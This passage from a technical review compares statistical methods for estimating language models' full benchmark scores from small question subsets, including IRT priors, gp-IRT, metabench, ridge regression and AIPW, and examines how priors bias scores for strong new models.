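| 90% | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| 95% | 4.9 | 9.8 |

For a model that would score 90% on the full benchmark, MAP has a slightly lower mean squared error than ML in ability but a clearly higher error in predicted score. ML can greatly overestimate ability, but this raises the predicted score only a little because the score is already close to 100%. An evaluator predicting a strong model's full-benchmark score may therefore do better without the prior, provided the ML estimate is stable enough to use.

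Maia Polo and colleagues prove that p-IRT approaches the best possible prediction as the number of answered questions grows. The proof assumes that the IRT model is correct and that its question parameters are known exactly. It gives no guarantee for a subset of 100 questions.

### Shrinking the score instead of the ability

p-IRT ignores the anchor weights, and it inherits any error in the IRT model. The researchers therefore mix it with the weighted observed score, in an estimate they call generalized p-IRT, or gp-IRT:

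gp-IRT = λ × (weighted observed score) + (1 − λ) × p-IRT

To choose λ, they treat the observed score as unbiased with variance v, and p-IRT as having a bias b but no variance. The mean squared error of the mixture is then

λ²v + (1 − λ)²b²

and it is smallest at λ = b²/(b² + v). For random questions, v is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the question scores. For anchors, the researchers assume by default that the standard deviation is half as large, which gives

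λ = b² / (b² + σ²/4n)

This weight has the same form as the one in Kelley's formula, with b² in place of the variance of true scores and σ²/4n in place of the error variance. gp-IRT therefore shrinks the observed score toward an IRT prediction for that language model instead of a population average. If a model scores 84% on the weighted anchors, p-IRT predicts 80% and λ is 0.59, the gp-IRT estimate is 82.4%.

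The next table uses a bias of 0.03 and a σ² of 0.25, the value for a model that gets half the questions right. The errors are in percentage points and are correct only if the formula's assumptions hold.

| Questions | Weight on observed score, random questions | Weight on observed score, anchors | Error of anchors alone | Error of gp-IRT with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
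| 100 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The weak point of gp-IRT is the assumption that p-IRT has no variance. In the example with 18 right answers out of 20, the observed score and p-IRT are both 90%, so gp-IRT is also 90% for any λ. If the model was lucky, its luck raised both numbers equally. gp-IRT can correct for an unrepresentative set of questions, but it can't correct for luck unless the ability estimate uses other evidence. Maia Polo and colleagues recommend estimating ability from several benchmarks at once, which adds such evidence. A prior would also add some. With the MAP ability and λ at 0.22, the prediction would be 84%.

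The researchers' method of estimating b also hides this variance. They calibrate the questions on one group of source models, estimate the abilities of a second group from half of all the questions, and compare predicted with actual scores on the other half. For the largest collection of benchmarks in their experiments, half is about 14,000 questions. The resulting b measures how badly the IRT model fits but includes almost none of the noise in an ability estimate from 100 answers. Also, b is an average absolute error, and for normally distributed errors the mean squared error is 1.57 times the square of that average.

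σ² is an average over the source models, so it suits some target models better than others. For a model with 90% accuracy, the true variance of the question scores is 0.09. With that variance, 100 anchors and a bias of 0.03, the formula would put a weight of 0.80 on the observed score instead of 0.59. All these simplifications give the IRT prediction too much weight for a strong model on a short subset. The assumption about anchors could offset them, since dividing the variance by four gives the observed score too much weight if the anchors are less precise than this implies.

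### Errors in the 2024 experiments

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on public results, many of them downloaded in January 2024. The results covered 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard (six benchmarks with about 29,000 questions, including MMLU), 30 models on HELM Lite (about 10,000 questions) and 100 models on AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions). They held out either randomly chosen models or, where dates were available, the most recent ones. With 100 questions per benchmark, the best methods predicted full-benchmark scores to within about two percentage points on average. On MMLU, the error was at most four points for all but one of 99 held-out models.

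In the method's code repository, Maia Polo and colleagues list the average absolute error, in percentage points, of each way of predicting a score from 100 anchor answers.

| Benchmark | Anchors alone | p-IRT | gp-IRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| WinoGrande | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
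| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

For a model with 60% accuracy, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.9 points. Compared with that, choosing and weighting the anchors removed roughly 1.5 points of error on MMLU, and the IRT prediction removed another 0.8, so most of the improvement came from the choice of questions. The researchers' own comparison also found an improvement over random selection, since it took more than 400 random questions on MMLU to match gp-IRT with 100 anchors.

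Mixing the anchor and p-IRT estimates, as gp-IRT does, helped most on GSM8K, where the IRT model fits poorly and p-IRT alone was worse than the anchors. Across the six leaderboard benchmarks, the average error was 1.9 points for the anchors, 1.7 for p-IRT and 1.6 for gp-IRT. On HellaSwag and AlpacaEval, gp-IRT did worse than the anchors alone, which conflicts with the paper's statement that mixing always matches or improves on them. One possible reason is that the researchers released whichever of five candidate subsets had the lowest test error for the anchors alone, which favors the anchors if the table describes the released subsets.

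None of these comparisons tests a prior on the target model's ability. The researchers also did not report predictions from a calibration without priors, so it is unknown how much regularizing the question parameters affects the predictions. The effect could be considerable, because the most complex version of the model estimates 16 numbers per question from the answers of about 300 source models.

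### metabench and the regression step

In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used the same six leaderboard benchmarks but had data from more than 5,000 models. They cut 28,632 questions to 858. For each benchmark, they first drew 10,000 random subsets and used the results to preselect 350 questions. They then fitted IRT models with a single ability, divided the ability scale into bands, and kept the most informative question in each band. This left 93 to 237 questions per benchmark.

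They estimated each model's ability with a standard prior, using either MAP or EAPsum, a version of EAP that gives the average ability based only on the number of right answers. They then fitted a generalized additive model to the source models to predict the full-benchmark score from the ability estimate and the share of right answers. This type of regression fits smooth curves instead of straight lines.

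This last step largely undoes the shrinkage from the prior, because a steeper curve makes up for a compressed ability scale. But the regression also does some shrinking of its own. Suppose the source models' full-benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the subset adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. The best straight line for predicting full scores from subset scores then has a slope of 100/125, or 0.8, which is Kelley's weight again. If the source models average 60%, a model with 90% on the subset gets a prediction of 84%. metabench therefore pulls predicted scores toward the average source model even if the ability estimate has no prior. (Ridge regression can make a similar prediction directly from the individual answers, without an IRT model.)

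On the 350-question subsets, MAP ability estimates predicted full scores better than EAPsum estimates when the regression also included the share of correct answers. EAPsum depends only on how many answers were correct, so it adds no new information to the regression, while MAP also reflects which questions the model got right. Both methods use a prior, so MAP's advantage comes from the question weights.

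The weights reduced the error a lot on some benchmarks. On HellaSwag, the root mean squared error was 0.85 percentage points with the 2PL ability, compared with 1.68 for the best of the 10,000 random subsets scored by the share of correct answers. On ARC the errors were 0.89 and 1.18, and on GSM8K they were almost equal, at 1.42 and 1.45. Kipnis and colleagues had not yet selected questions by how informative they were, so the IRT model accounts for most of the gain.

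The results for the final, smaller subsets are harder to attribute.

| Benchmark | Questions | Own answers only | Answers from all six benchmarks | Best of 10,000 random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 145 | 1.30 | 1.17 | 1.67 |
| GSM8K | 237 | 1.78 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| HellaSwag | 93 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| MMLU | 96 | 1.74 | 1.43 | 1.91 |
| TruthfulQA | 154 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 1.70 |
| WinoGrande | 133 | 1.66 | 1.20 | 1.89 |

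The chosen questions beat even the best random subset on every benchmark except GSM8K. However, predictions from the chosen subsets used an IRT ability estimate as well as the share of right answers, while predictions from the random subsets used only the share. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of choosing questions from the effect of weighting them. Using all six benchmarks lowered the average error from 1.60 to 1.24 points because each prediction then drew on more evidence, all 858 answers.

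Kipnis and colleagues report an average absolute error of 0.97 points on MMLU, half that of tinyBenchmarks. They used more than ten times as many models and pooled the answers from all their subsets, so the comparison doesn't show that their IRT model or their scoring is better. They argue that the 395 models in tinyBenchmarks were too few to fit up to 15 abilities. This concern is reasonable, but neither experiment isolates the effect of the number of models.

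Both sets of errors may also be lower than they would be for a new family of models. Many models on the leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of others, and a random split puts close relatives of the held-out models among the source models. Kipnis and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of independence could distort the question parameters. It probably also makes prediction easier.

A small fixed subset is also easy to train on. Kipnis and colleagues fine-tuned three small Llama models on one version of metabench. The models' scores on that version rose by 5.8 to 8.1 points, but by only 0.4 to 3.3 on a second version with different questions. A full-benchmark score predicted from the first version would therefore be too high, and shrinkage would remove only part of the excess.

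### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tests question choice more cleanly. The researchers collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and held out a quarter of the models in each of 20 random splits. They estimated ability by MAP with a standard normal prior, then used a spline regression, another way of fitting smooth curves, to predict the full score from the ability estimate and the subset score. For comparison, they drew 100 random subsets with the same number of questions from each benchmark and predicted full scores from them in the same way.

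Three fixed tests of 25 questions each covered the three traits that the researchers found in the benchmarks.

| Trait | Error, chosen questions | Error, random questions | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

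An online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes these errors as about 5% of a standard deviation, which is hard to reconcile with the rank correlations. A correlation of 0.94 usually means errors of about a third of a standard deviation, and 0.83 means more than half. The errors are more likely measured as shares of the full score, which would make them roughly four to seven percentage points.

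Since the scoring was the same in both conditions, the differences come from the choice of questions. Using the fixed test instead of random questions lowered the error by about a quarter for refusal strictness but hardly at all for contextual harm. For an average over all eight benchmarks, the fixed test was more accurate with 10 to 50 questions, but random questions were more accurate on longer tests. One likely reason is that the most informative questions aren't representative of the benchmark, while a random sample becomes more representative as it grows.

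Choosing questions adaptively for each model helped more. Ten questions chosen this way predicted the scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. But with 50 questions, random subsets matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks.

In every condition, the researchers put priors on both the question parameters and the models' abilities. They didn't repeat the score predictions with maximum likelihood, so these results can't show whether the prior on ability made the predicted scores more accurate.

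## When the tested model is stronger than the models behind the prior

A prior fitted to the source models, which supplied the calibration data, is appropriate when the target model resembles a random draw from them. But evaluators mostly test new models, which are usually stronger. When a new model is stronger, the prior pulls its score down toward the source models' average.

### Why a new model is not a random draw

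The mismatch between the prior and the tested models can be large. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, 67 of the 77 models tested on Anthropic Red Team had fitted abilities of 1.19 or more, whereas the standard normal prior puts only about 12% of models, or 9 of the 77, above that level. Each model had answered 1,000 prompts, so the answers outweighed the prior, but with 20 prompts the prior would have strongly influenced the estimates.

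Many source models are also variants of one another. Suppose 200 of 300 source models are fine-tuned versions of one base model, with abilities near −0.5, and the other 100 average 1.0. The population mean is then about 0, but counting the 200 variants as one model would raise it to almost 1. The center of the prior therefore depends on which base models people fine-tuned most. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, kept only one setting of each model when they compiled public benchmark scores, because near-duplicates would have made the missing scores trivial to predict.

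Collecting more source models helps less when their results are correlated. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, study how far a random subset's scores differ from the full-benchmark scores. If M models' results on the same questions have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their errors has a standard deviation √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M) times that of a single model. With ρ = 0.3, 300 models give a factor of 0.55, the same as 3.3 independent models would. Ling and colleagues attribute the correlation to shared base models, overlapping training data and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Even unrelated models' results would be somewhat correlated, since some questions are hard for all models.

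A normal prior also fits badly if abilities form clusters. Suppose 80% of source models have abilities around −0.5 and 20% around 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each cluster. The overall mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.12. Suppose also that the tested model answers 18 of 20 questions correctly, and each question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. A normal prior with the overall mean and standard deviation gives a posterior mean of about 1.7. A prior with two clusters gives about 2.1, because 18 right answers almost rule out the weaker cluster.

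### What the prior costs a strong model

A new model with a true ability of 3 would be in the top 0.13% of a standard normal population. It has a 95% chance of answering each of the 20 questions correctly, so it gets about 19 right. Its MAP estimate is then 1.81, which corresponds to a success rate of 86%.

The loss comes from the last term in the MAP equation for this subset, r = 20P(θ) + θ, which acts as a deduction from the number of right answers. At an estimate of 1.81, the deduction is 1.8 answers, so the model is scored as if it had 17.2 right instead of 19. With 500 such questions, the model gets about 476 right and the deduction is 2.9 answers, which hardly matters, so the estimate is 2.87.

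Shrinkage lowers the expected error only if the squared distance from the prior mean is less than 2τ² + s². This model is 3 from the prior mean, while the limit is about 1.8 with 20 questions and 1.4 with 500. Shrinkage therefore raises the expected error in both cases, but by much more with 20 questions, where MAP's mean squared error is about 3.5 times that of maximum likelihood. With 500 questions, the root mean squared error under the normal approximation is 0.24 with shrinkage and 0.21 without. The actual increase is smaller, because the approximation shrinks strong results too much.

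Harder questions also reduce the pull toward the prior mean. If the 20 questions had difficulty 3, the model would get about 10 right and its MAP estimate would be 2.49. An evaluator who expects stronger models can limit the pull by including harder questions in the fixed subset, provided enough source models could solve them for their difficulty to be calibrated.

### Regression trained on weaker models

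Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, predict full-benchmark scores without estimating an ability. Their main tool is ridge regression, which gives each question in the subset a weight wⱼ. If xₘⱼ is source model m's result on question j and yₘ is its full-benchmark score, the weights minimize

Σₘ (yₘ − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼxₘⱼ)² + κ Σⱼ wⱼ²

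The second term penalizes large weights, and the researchers choose its strength κ by cross-validation. This gives the same weights as a MAP estimate with a normal prior centered at zero. As κ grows, the weights shrink and every prediction moves toward the source models' average score. A second version, kernel ridge regression, also accounts for pairs of questions, so getting two particular questions right can count for more or less than the sum of their separate contributions.

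Bowyer and colleagues choose the questions with a method called mRMR (minimum redundancy maximum relevance). It adds one question at a time, favoring questions whose results are strongly related to the full score but only weakly related to results on the questions already chosen. Their main tests cover 448 models on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard and up to 83 models on six benchmarks from HELM. The 15 to 50 source models cover the whole range of scores.

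The researchers then made the task harder by drawing the source models only from the bottom 50% or 70% and testing on the top 30%. The table shows results for the seven leaderboard benchmarks, with 30 source models and 10% of the questions. Errors are root mean squared errors in percentage points, averaged with more weight on benchmarks where scores vary little. The last two columns give Kendall's τ between predicted and true rankings.

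| Questions and prediction | Error, similar models | Error, bottom 50% | Error, bottom 70% | τ, similar models | τ, bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, kernel ridge | 1.93 | 11.36 | 8.58 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| mRMR, ridge | 2.22 | 12.17 | 9.14 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, kernel ridge | 2.31 | 11.18 | 8.51 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge | 2.48 | 11.32 | 8.35 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
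| gp-IRT | 2.35 | 4.28 | 4.10 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Anchor points | 4.88 | 11.69 | 10.11 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Random, plain average | 3.54 | 3.82 | 3.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Random, AIPW | 3.02 | 3.57 | 3.52 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

When source and target models are alike, kernel ridge regression on well-chosen questions has the lowest error and the best ranking. It beats gp-IRT, which mixes weighted answers with an IRT prediction, by about 0.4 points. Plain ridge regression beats gp-IRT only with questions selected by mRMR. With just 15 source models, gp-IRT had the lowest errors, because 15 models are too few to identify the informative questions. Bowyer and colleagues also found that gp-IRT usually did best with a single ability per model.

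When the target models are stronger, the ranking of the methods reverses. Every method except AIPW does worse than averaging the answers to random questions, and ridge regression is off by 8 to 12 points.

In the regression example for metabench, the source models averaged 60% and the best line had a slope of 0.8, so a model with 72% on the subset would get a prediction of 70%. If scores are normally distributed and the line is fitted only to the bottom half of those models, their mean is 52% and their standard deviation is 6 points instead of 10. The slope drops to 0.59 because noise now makes up more of the differences between subset scores. The lower mean and the flatter slope both reduce the prediction for the same model, which falls to 64%.

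This compression appears even when the source models cover the full range. Bowyer and colleagues observed that their predictions were slightly too high for the weakest models and slightly too low for the strongest. They advise against using their subsets for models far outside the source models' range.

But compression can't be the whole problem, because squeezing all predictions together would leave the ranking unchanged, and Kendall's τ fell from 0.84 to 0.51. The question weights must also have made the ranking less accurate. Madaan and colleagues had found that questions that separate weak models well often fail to separate strong ones, which would have this effect.

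Anchor points probably fail for another reason. The clusters here depend on which source models got each question right. If every source model failed the same 400 of 1,000 questions, those questions all end up in one cluster, and a single question carries 40% of the weight.

gp-IRT holds up much better than ridge regression. One likely reason is that it estimates the target model's ability by maximum likelihood, without a prior, so the estimate can go above those of all the source models. The experiment therefore doesn't test a prior on ability directly. Ridge regression is the closest substitute, since it also pulls predictions toward the source models.

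Bowyer and colleagues also held out whole model families, such as Qwen or Llama, while the source models still covered the full range of scores. On six benchmarks, the error of kernel ridge regression with mRMR questions rose only from 1.90 to 1.92, and gp-IRT's from 2.33 to 2.61. In these data, testing models from an unfamiliar family raised the error much less than testing models stronger than the source models.

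### Correcting the average of a random sample

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed using augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) to score models that are stronger than the source models. AIPW is an older statistical method for dealing with missing data.

The target model first answers n random questions out of the benchmark's N. The analyst then fits a ridge regression that predicts the target model's result on a question from the source models' results on the same question. This regression learns from questions, whereas the one in the previous experiment learns from models. It supplies a prediction for every question in the benchmark, and the estimated score is

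average result on the n questions + (N − n)/N × (average prediction for the unanswered questions − average prediction for the answered ones)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right on a benchmark of 1,000. The predictions average 80% for the answered questions and 74% for the others, which suggests that the sample was too easy. The estimate is 80 + 0.9 × (74 − 80), or 74.6%.

The formula uses only the difference between the two average predictions, so the estimate would stay the same if every prediction were ten points too low. As the number of random questions grows, AIPW therefore approaches the true score even if the regression is poor. The method uses the source models to estimate which questions are hard, but requires no assumption about how good the target model is.

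This protection depends on choosing the questions at random. An evaluator who wants a fixed subset can draw one at random and reuse it, but all models then share the same sampling error, so their scores may all be too high or all be too low.

Zhang and colleagues compared eleven methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In one setting they chose the source models at random, and in the other they used the bottom 50% as source models and the top 30% as targets. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points for five of the methods. (p-IRT fills in the unanswered questions with IRT predictions.)

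| Method | Similar, 50 questions | Similar, 100 | Similar, 200 | Stronger, 50 questions | Stronger, 100 | Stronger, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, plain average | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Random, ridge | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Random, AIPW | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

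For similar models, ridge regression beats the IRT methods with 50 questions, ties with them at 100 and is slightly worse at 200. For stronger models, ridge regression's error barely falls as questions are added. Noise would shrink with a longer test, so nearly all of this error is bias.

For stronger models, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but not by much. It reduced the error by an average of 12.6% with 50 questions and 2.3% with 200. In the experiment by Bowyer and colleagues, the confidence intervals of AIPW and the plain average overlapped.

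The gain depends on how strongly the predictions correlate with the target model's results. If the correlation is ρ and the subset is a small part of the benchmark, AIPW removes up to a fraction ρ² of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, it removes up to 25% of the variance, which lowers the typical error by up to 13%, about what Zhang and colleagues found for stronger models. The 30% reduction in error for similar models would need a correlation of about 0.7.

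They also measured how similar each target model was to the source models by how often two models both succeed or both fail on a question, corrected for chance. Two models that each get 80% right would agree on 68% of questions by chance. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Almost every method, including AIPW, had larger errors for less similar target models, but the plain average did not.

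In Zhang and colleagues' figures, a plain average over twice as many random questions beats every other method for stronger models, but not for similar ones. For stronger models, the plain average has an error of 3.1 points with 100 questions, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50. For similar models, its error is 3.3 points with 100 questions, compared with 2.9 for ridge regression with 50. This contradicts their conclusion that the plain average is best even for similar models.

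Ling and colleagues tested other kinds of mismatch. Their method, BestRand, draws 128 random subsets and keeps the one where a few source models' average scores are closest to their averages on a larger pool of questions. It then reports the target model's plain average on that subset, so it uses the source models only to check that the questions are representative. The table shows average absolute errors in percentage points.

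| Source models → target models | tinyBenchmarks | Random | BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores → high scores | 2.46 | 2.02 | 1.74 |
| High scores → low scores | 3.03 | 1.78 | 1.61 |
| Some families → other families | 2.20 | 1.97 | 1.70 |
| Older → newer | 2.27 | 2.01 | 1.73 |

tinyBenchmarks, the source of p-IRT and gp-IRT, does worse than random questions in every row. That isn't entirely due to the mismatch. In the main experiment of Ling and colleagues, which used only five source models, tinyBenchmarks was also slightly worse than random questions on text benchmarks (3.65 against 3.47 points, averaged over subset sizes). Five models are far too few to calibrate an IRT model well.

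### Wider and heavier-tailed priors

An evaluator who still needs an ability estimate can weaken the prior, most simply by widening it. Raising the prior's standard deviation to 2 changes the estimate for the model with 19 correct answers from 1.81 to 2.44.

Another option is a prior with heavier tails. A normal prior pulls harder the farther an estimate is from the mean. The pull from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is 4θ/(3 + θ²), measured in right answers on the 20-question subset. It peaks at 1.2 answers for an ability of 1.7 and then declines, reaching 1.0 at 3 and 0.7 at 5. Under this prior, the model with 19 right answers gets an ability estimate of 2.13, which rises to 2.94 if it answers 476 of 500 questions correctly.

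The table compares exact mean squared errors on the 20-question subset at five true abilities.

| Estimate | 0 | 1 | 2.20 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP, standard normal prior | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 1.41 | 3.97 |
| MAP, t prior | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.96 |
| MAP, normal prior with standard deviation 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Warm's weighted likelihood | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
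| Maximum likelihood, perfect score as 19.5 right | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The t prior barely increases the error near the middle and nearly halves it at an ability of 3. The wider normal prior loses most of the gain in accuracy for average models but has the lowest error at an ability of 2.20, so it is a better default than the standard normal for an evaluator who mostly tests strong models. At an ability of 4, the estimates without a population prior are more accurate than any of the three MAP estimates, because these questions are too easy to show how strong the model is and any prior centered at 0 pulls the estimate down.

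### Priors that use what is known about the model

The analyst can shift the prior's mean instead of widening the prior. Ability tends to rise with release date and training compute, so a regression on these could predict a new model's ability before it answers any questions. The prediction becomes the prior mean, and the spread of the regression's errors becomes the prior's standard deviation.

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, give a formula for the possible gain under normal assumptions. A predictor that has a correlation of ρ with ability reduces the prior variance from τ² to v = (1 − ρ²)τ², and the average squared error becomes

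s²v / (s² + v)

If τ = 1 and a model gets 18 of 20 questions right, the error variance s² is 0.56 and the posterior variance without a predictor is 0.36. A predictor with a correlation of 0.5 lowers the posterior variance to 0.32, and one with a correlation of 0.8 lowers it to 0.22. With 500 questions and 90% right, even the stronger predictor lowers it by only 4%, because the answers already almost completely determine the score.

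A better prior mean also keeps strong models' scores from being shrunk too far. Suppose the regression predicts 2.5 for a new release, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The model with a true ability of 3 is then 0.5 from the prior mean, and with 19 correct answers its estimate is 2.63. Shrinkage helps this model if the distance is below about 1.4, so it is well within the limit. But a small model released in the same month might have an ability of 1, which is 1.5 from the prior mean. Its limit is about 1.0, so this prior makes its score less accurate. Release date alone is therefore a poor basis for a prior when companies release large and small models together.

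Scores on other benchmarks are more specific to the model. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) finds strong agreement between the abilities it estimates on paired benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's BenchPress predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the ones it has. Their data cover 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but only 23% of the possible scores were available.

BenchPress first converts percentage scores to log odds and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then describes each score as the sum of an overall level, an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark and a correction. The correction is based on two numbers per model and two per benchmark, with a ridge penalty on their size. With half of each model's scores hidden, the median error was 4.6 percentage points.

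If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be 6.8 points. Such a prediction contains as much information as about 20 random questions for a model that scores 90%, or about 50 for one that scores 50%. Adding it to a 20-question test could double the information about a strong model. The real errors have heavier tails, so the prediction would sometimes be far off.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted 27 new models using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score per model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The improvement is partly an artifact, because they count the known scores as errors of zero. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, 40% of its errors are zero, so the median of all 25 is about the 17th percentile of the errors on the 15 predicted scores.

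BenchPress made better predictions for the newest third of the models when it learned from the middle third than from the oldest. Removing a model's closest peers, those with a correlation of at least 0.95 across benchmarks, made its scores harder to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress is unreliable for a model without a close neighbor, which new frontier models often lack.

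Shrinkage toward a prediction can also be combined with a correction like AIPW's. Li and Ignatiadis first use predictions to reduce the noise in each estimate without adding bias, then shrink the result toward the predictions. They choose the amount of shrinkage by estimating the total error from the data, so the method relies less on poor predictions. But the method is meant for many parallel problems and assumes they are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes one from another. An evaluator who knows that one model is newer and stronger than the rest can't assume that the average gain applies to that model.

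### Scoring a model by its pedigree

A prior based on a model's developer, family or release date gives the model credit for things other than its answers. Suppose one model has a well-known developer and gets the prior with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.6, while another from an unknown developer gets the standard normal. The first scores 2.16 with 17 right out of 20, and the second scores 1.81 with 19 right. These scores may be the best available estimates, but a leaderboard based on them would rank the first model higher because of its developer's reputation. Psychometricians disagree about using group priors in human exams for the same reason.

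An experiment by Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggests how much knowing a model's name helps in predicting its scores. They asked GPT-5.5 to predict missing benchmark scores from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points when the model and benchmark names were hidden, about the same as BenchPress's, and 3.5 points when they were visible. Some of the improvement may come from published results that GPT-5.5 had memorized, so 1.2 points is probably an upper limit on how much reputation alone helps.

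Family membership improved predictions less than similarity between models' scores did. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all other models from the same provider, the change in error didn't meet their 1% significance threshold, although it came close on one of their two measures (p = 0.011). A prior based on other benchmark scores may therefore capture most of the benefit of a family prior while still depending on the model's own results. But it can also be distorted by problems with those scores, since many come from the developers themselves and a different testing setup can change a result by more than five points.

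How much circularity is acceptable depends on the use. A developer choosing which of 30 checkpoints to run on the full benchmark wants the most accurate guess, and past results are legitimate evidence. But an evaluator who wants to find out whether a new model is better than its predecessor partly assumes the answer by centering the prior on the predecessor. That prior is also most likely to hide the results the evaluator most needs to see, such as a safety score that fell unexpectedly after a change in training.

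Circularity gets worse if shrunken scores become the data for the next prior. With a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.56, the first round of shrunken scores has a standard deviation of 0.80. If an analyst uses that as the standard deviation of the next prior, the second round's scores have a standard deviation of 0.67, and the third round's have 0.55. Real differences between models would gradually disappear from the scores, even though the models' answers hadn't changed. Evaluators can avoid this by storing the raw answers and fitting each new prior to them.

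## Errors and penalties in question difficulty, discrimination and slope

Analysts estimate the question parameters from a limited number of source models, but scoring treats these estimates as exact. Errors in the parameters and the penalties that analysts add during calibration to keep those errors small can each distort an ability estimate as much as a badly chosen prior on ability.

### What a few dozen models reveal about a question

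In calibration, a question's difficulty estimate becomes more precise as more models attempt it, just as a model's ability estimate becomes more precise as it attempts more questions. Suppose 30 source models have known abilities that follow a standard normal distribution. In the Rasch model, their answers provide about 6.2 units of information on a question of difficulty 0, so its estimated difficulty has a standard error of 0.40. For a question of difficulty 2, the standard error is 0.54, because few of the models have a nearly even chance of solving it.

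Independent difficulty errors with a standard deviation of 0.40 do little harm on a fixed subset. Over 20 questions of difficulty 0, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.40/√20, or 0.09, while the ability estimate of an average model has a standard error of 0.45. The average error is also the same for every model that answers the subset, and in the Rasch model it can't change their order. But the errors don't average out if the source models share a weakness, such as long arithmetic, because every question of that kind then gets too high a difficulty estimate.

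Discrimination is harder to estimate. With the same 30 models, the discrimination estimate for a question of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 has a standard error of 0.48, so it could easily be 0.5 or 1.5. With 300 models, the standard error is 0.15.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that a question's estimated discrimination grows without limit if the question perfectly splits the source models, with every model above some ability getting it right and every model below getting it wrong. Its estimated difficulty diverges if every model gets it right or every model gets it wrong. With 12 source models, all of them solve a question of difficulty −2 about 13% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time with 30 models.

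A perfect split can also be luck. If 12 models answer a question by tossing a coin, there is a 0.27% chance that the stronger models all get it right and the weaker ones all get it wrong. In a benchmark with 1,000 such questions, about three would appear to have infinite discrimination.

### Priors on difficulty and discrimination

Analysts can prevent infinite estimates by putting priors on the question parameters too. The usual choices are a normal prior on difficulty and a normal prior on the logarithm of discrimination, which keeps discrimination positive. The analyst then subtracts two penalties from the log-likelihood for each question:

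(b − μ_b)² / (2τ_b²) + (ln a − μ_a)² / (2τ_a²)

*Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models* (2021) uses a difficulty prior with mean 0 and variance 3. Its prior on log discrimination has a mean and variance of 0.5 each, which puts about two-thirds of the probability on discriminations between 0.5 and 2.5.

Software defaults can be much weaker. Lalor and Rodriguez (2022) present *py-irt*, a Python library for fitting Bayesian IRT models to large datasets. Its "vague" priors for the Rasch model give ability a standard deviation of 1 and difficulty a standard deviation of 1,000, so difficulty is almost unconstrained. The library uses these priors when the analyst doesn't specify any, according to the log in its tutorial, *Intro to IRT*.

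The tutorial simulates ten test takers and 1,000 questions. The Rasch fit recovers all ten abilities to within 0.6, but it estimates one question's difficulty at 32.7 when the true value is 3.9, presumably because nobody solved it. The vague prior's penalty for that estimate is 0.0005, while a prior with variance 3 would give a penalty of 178.

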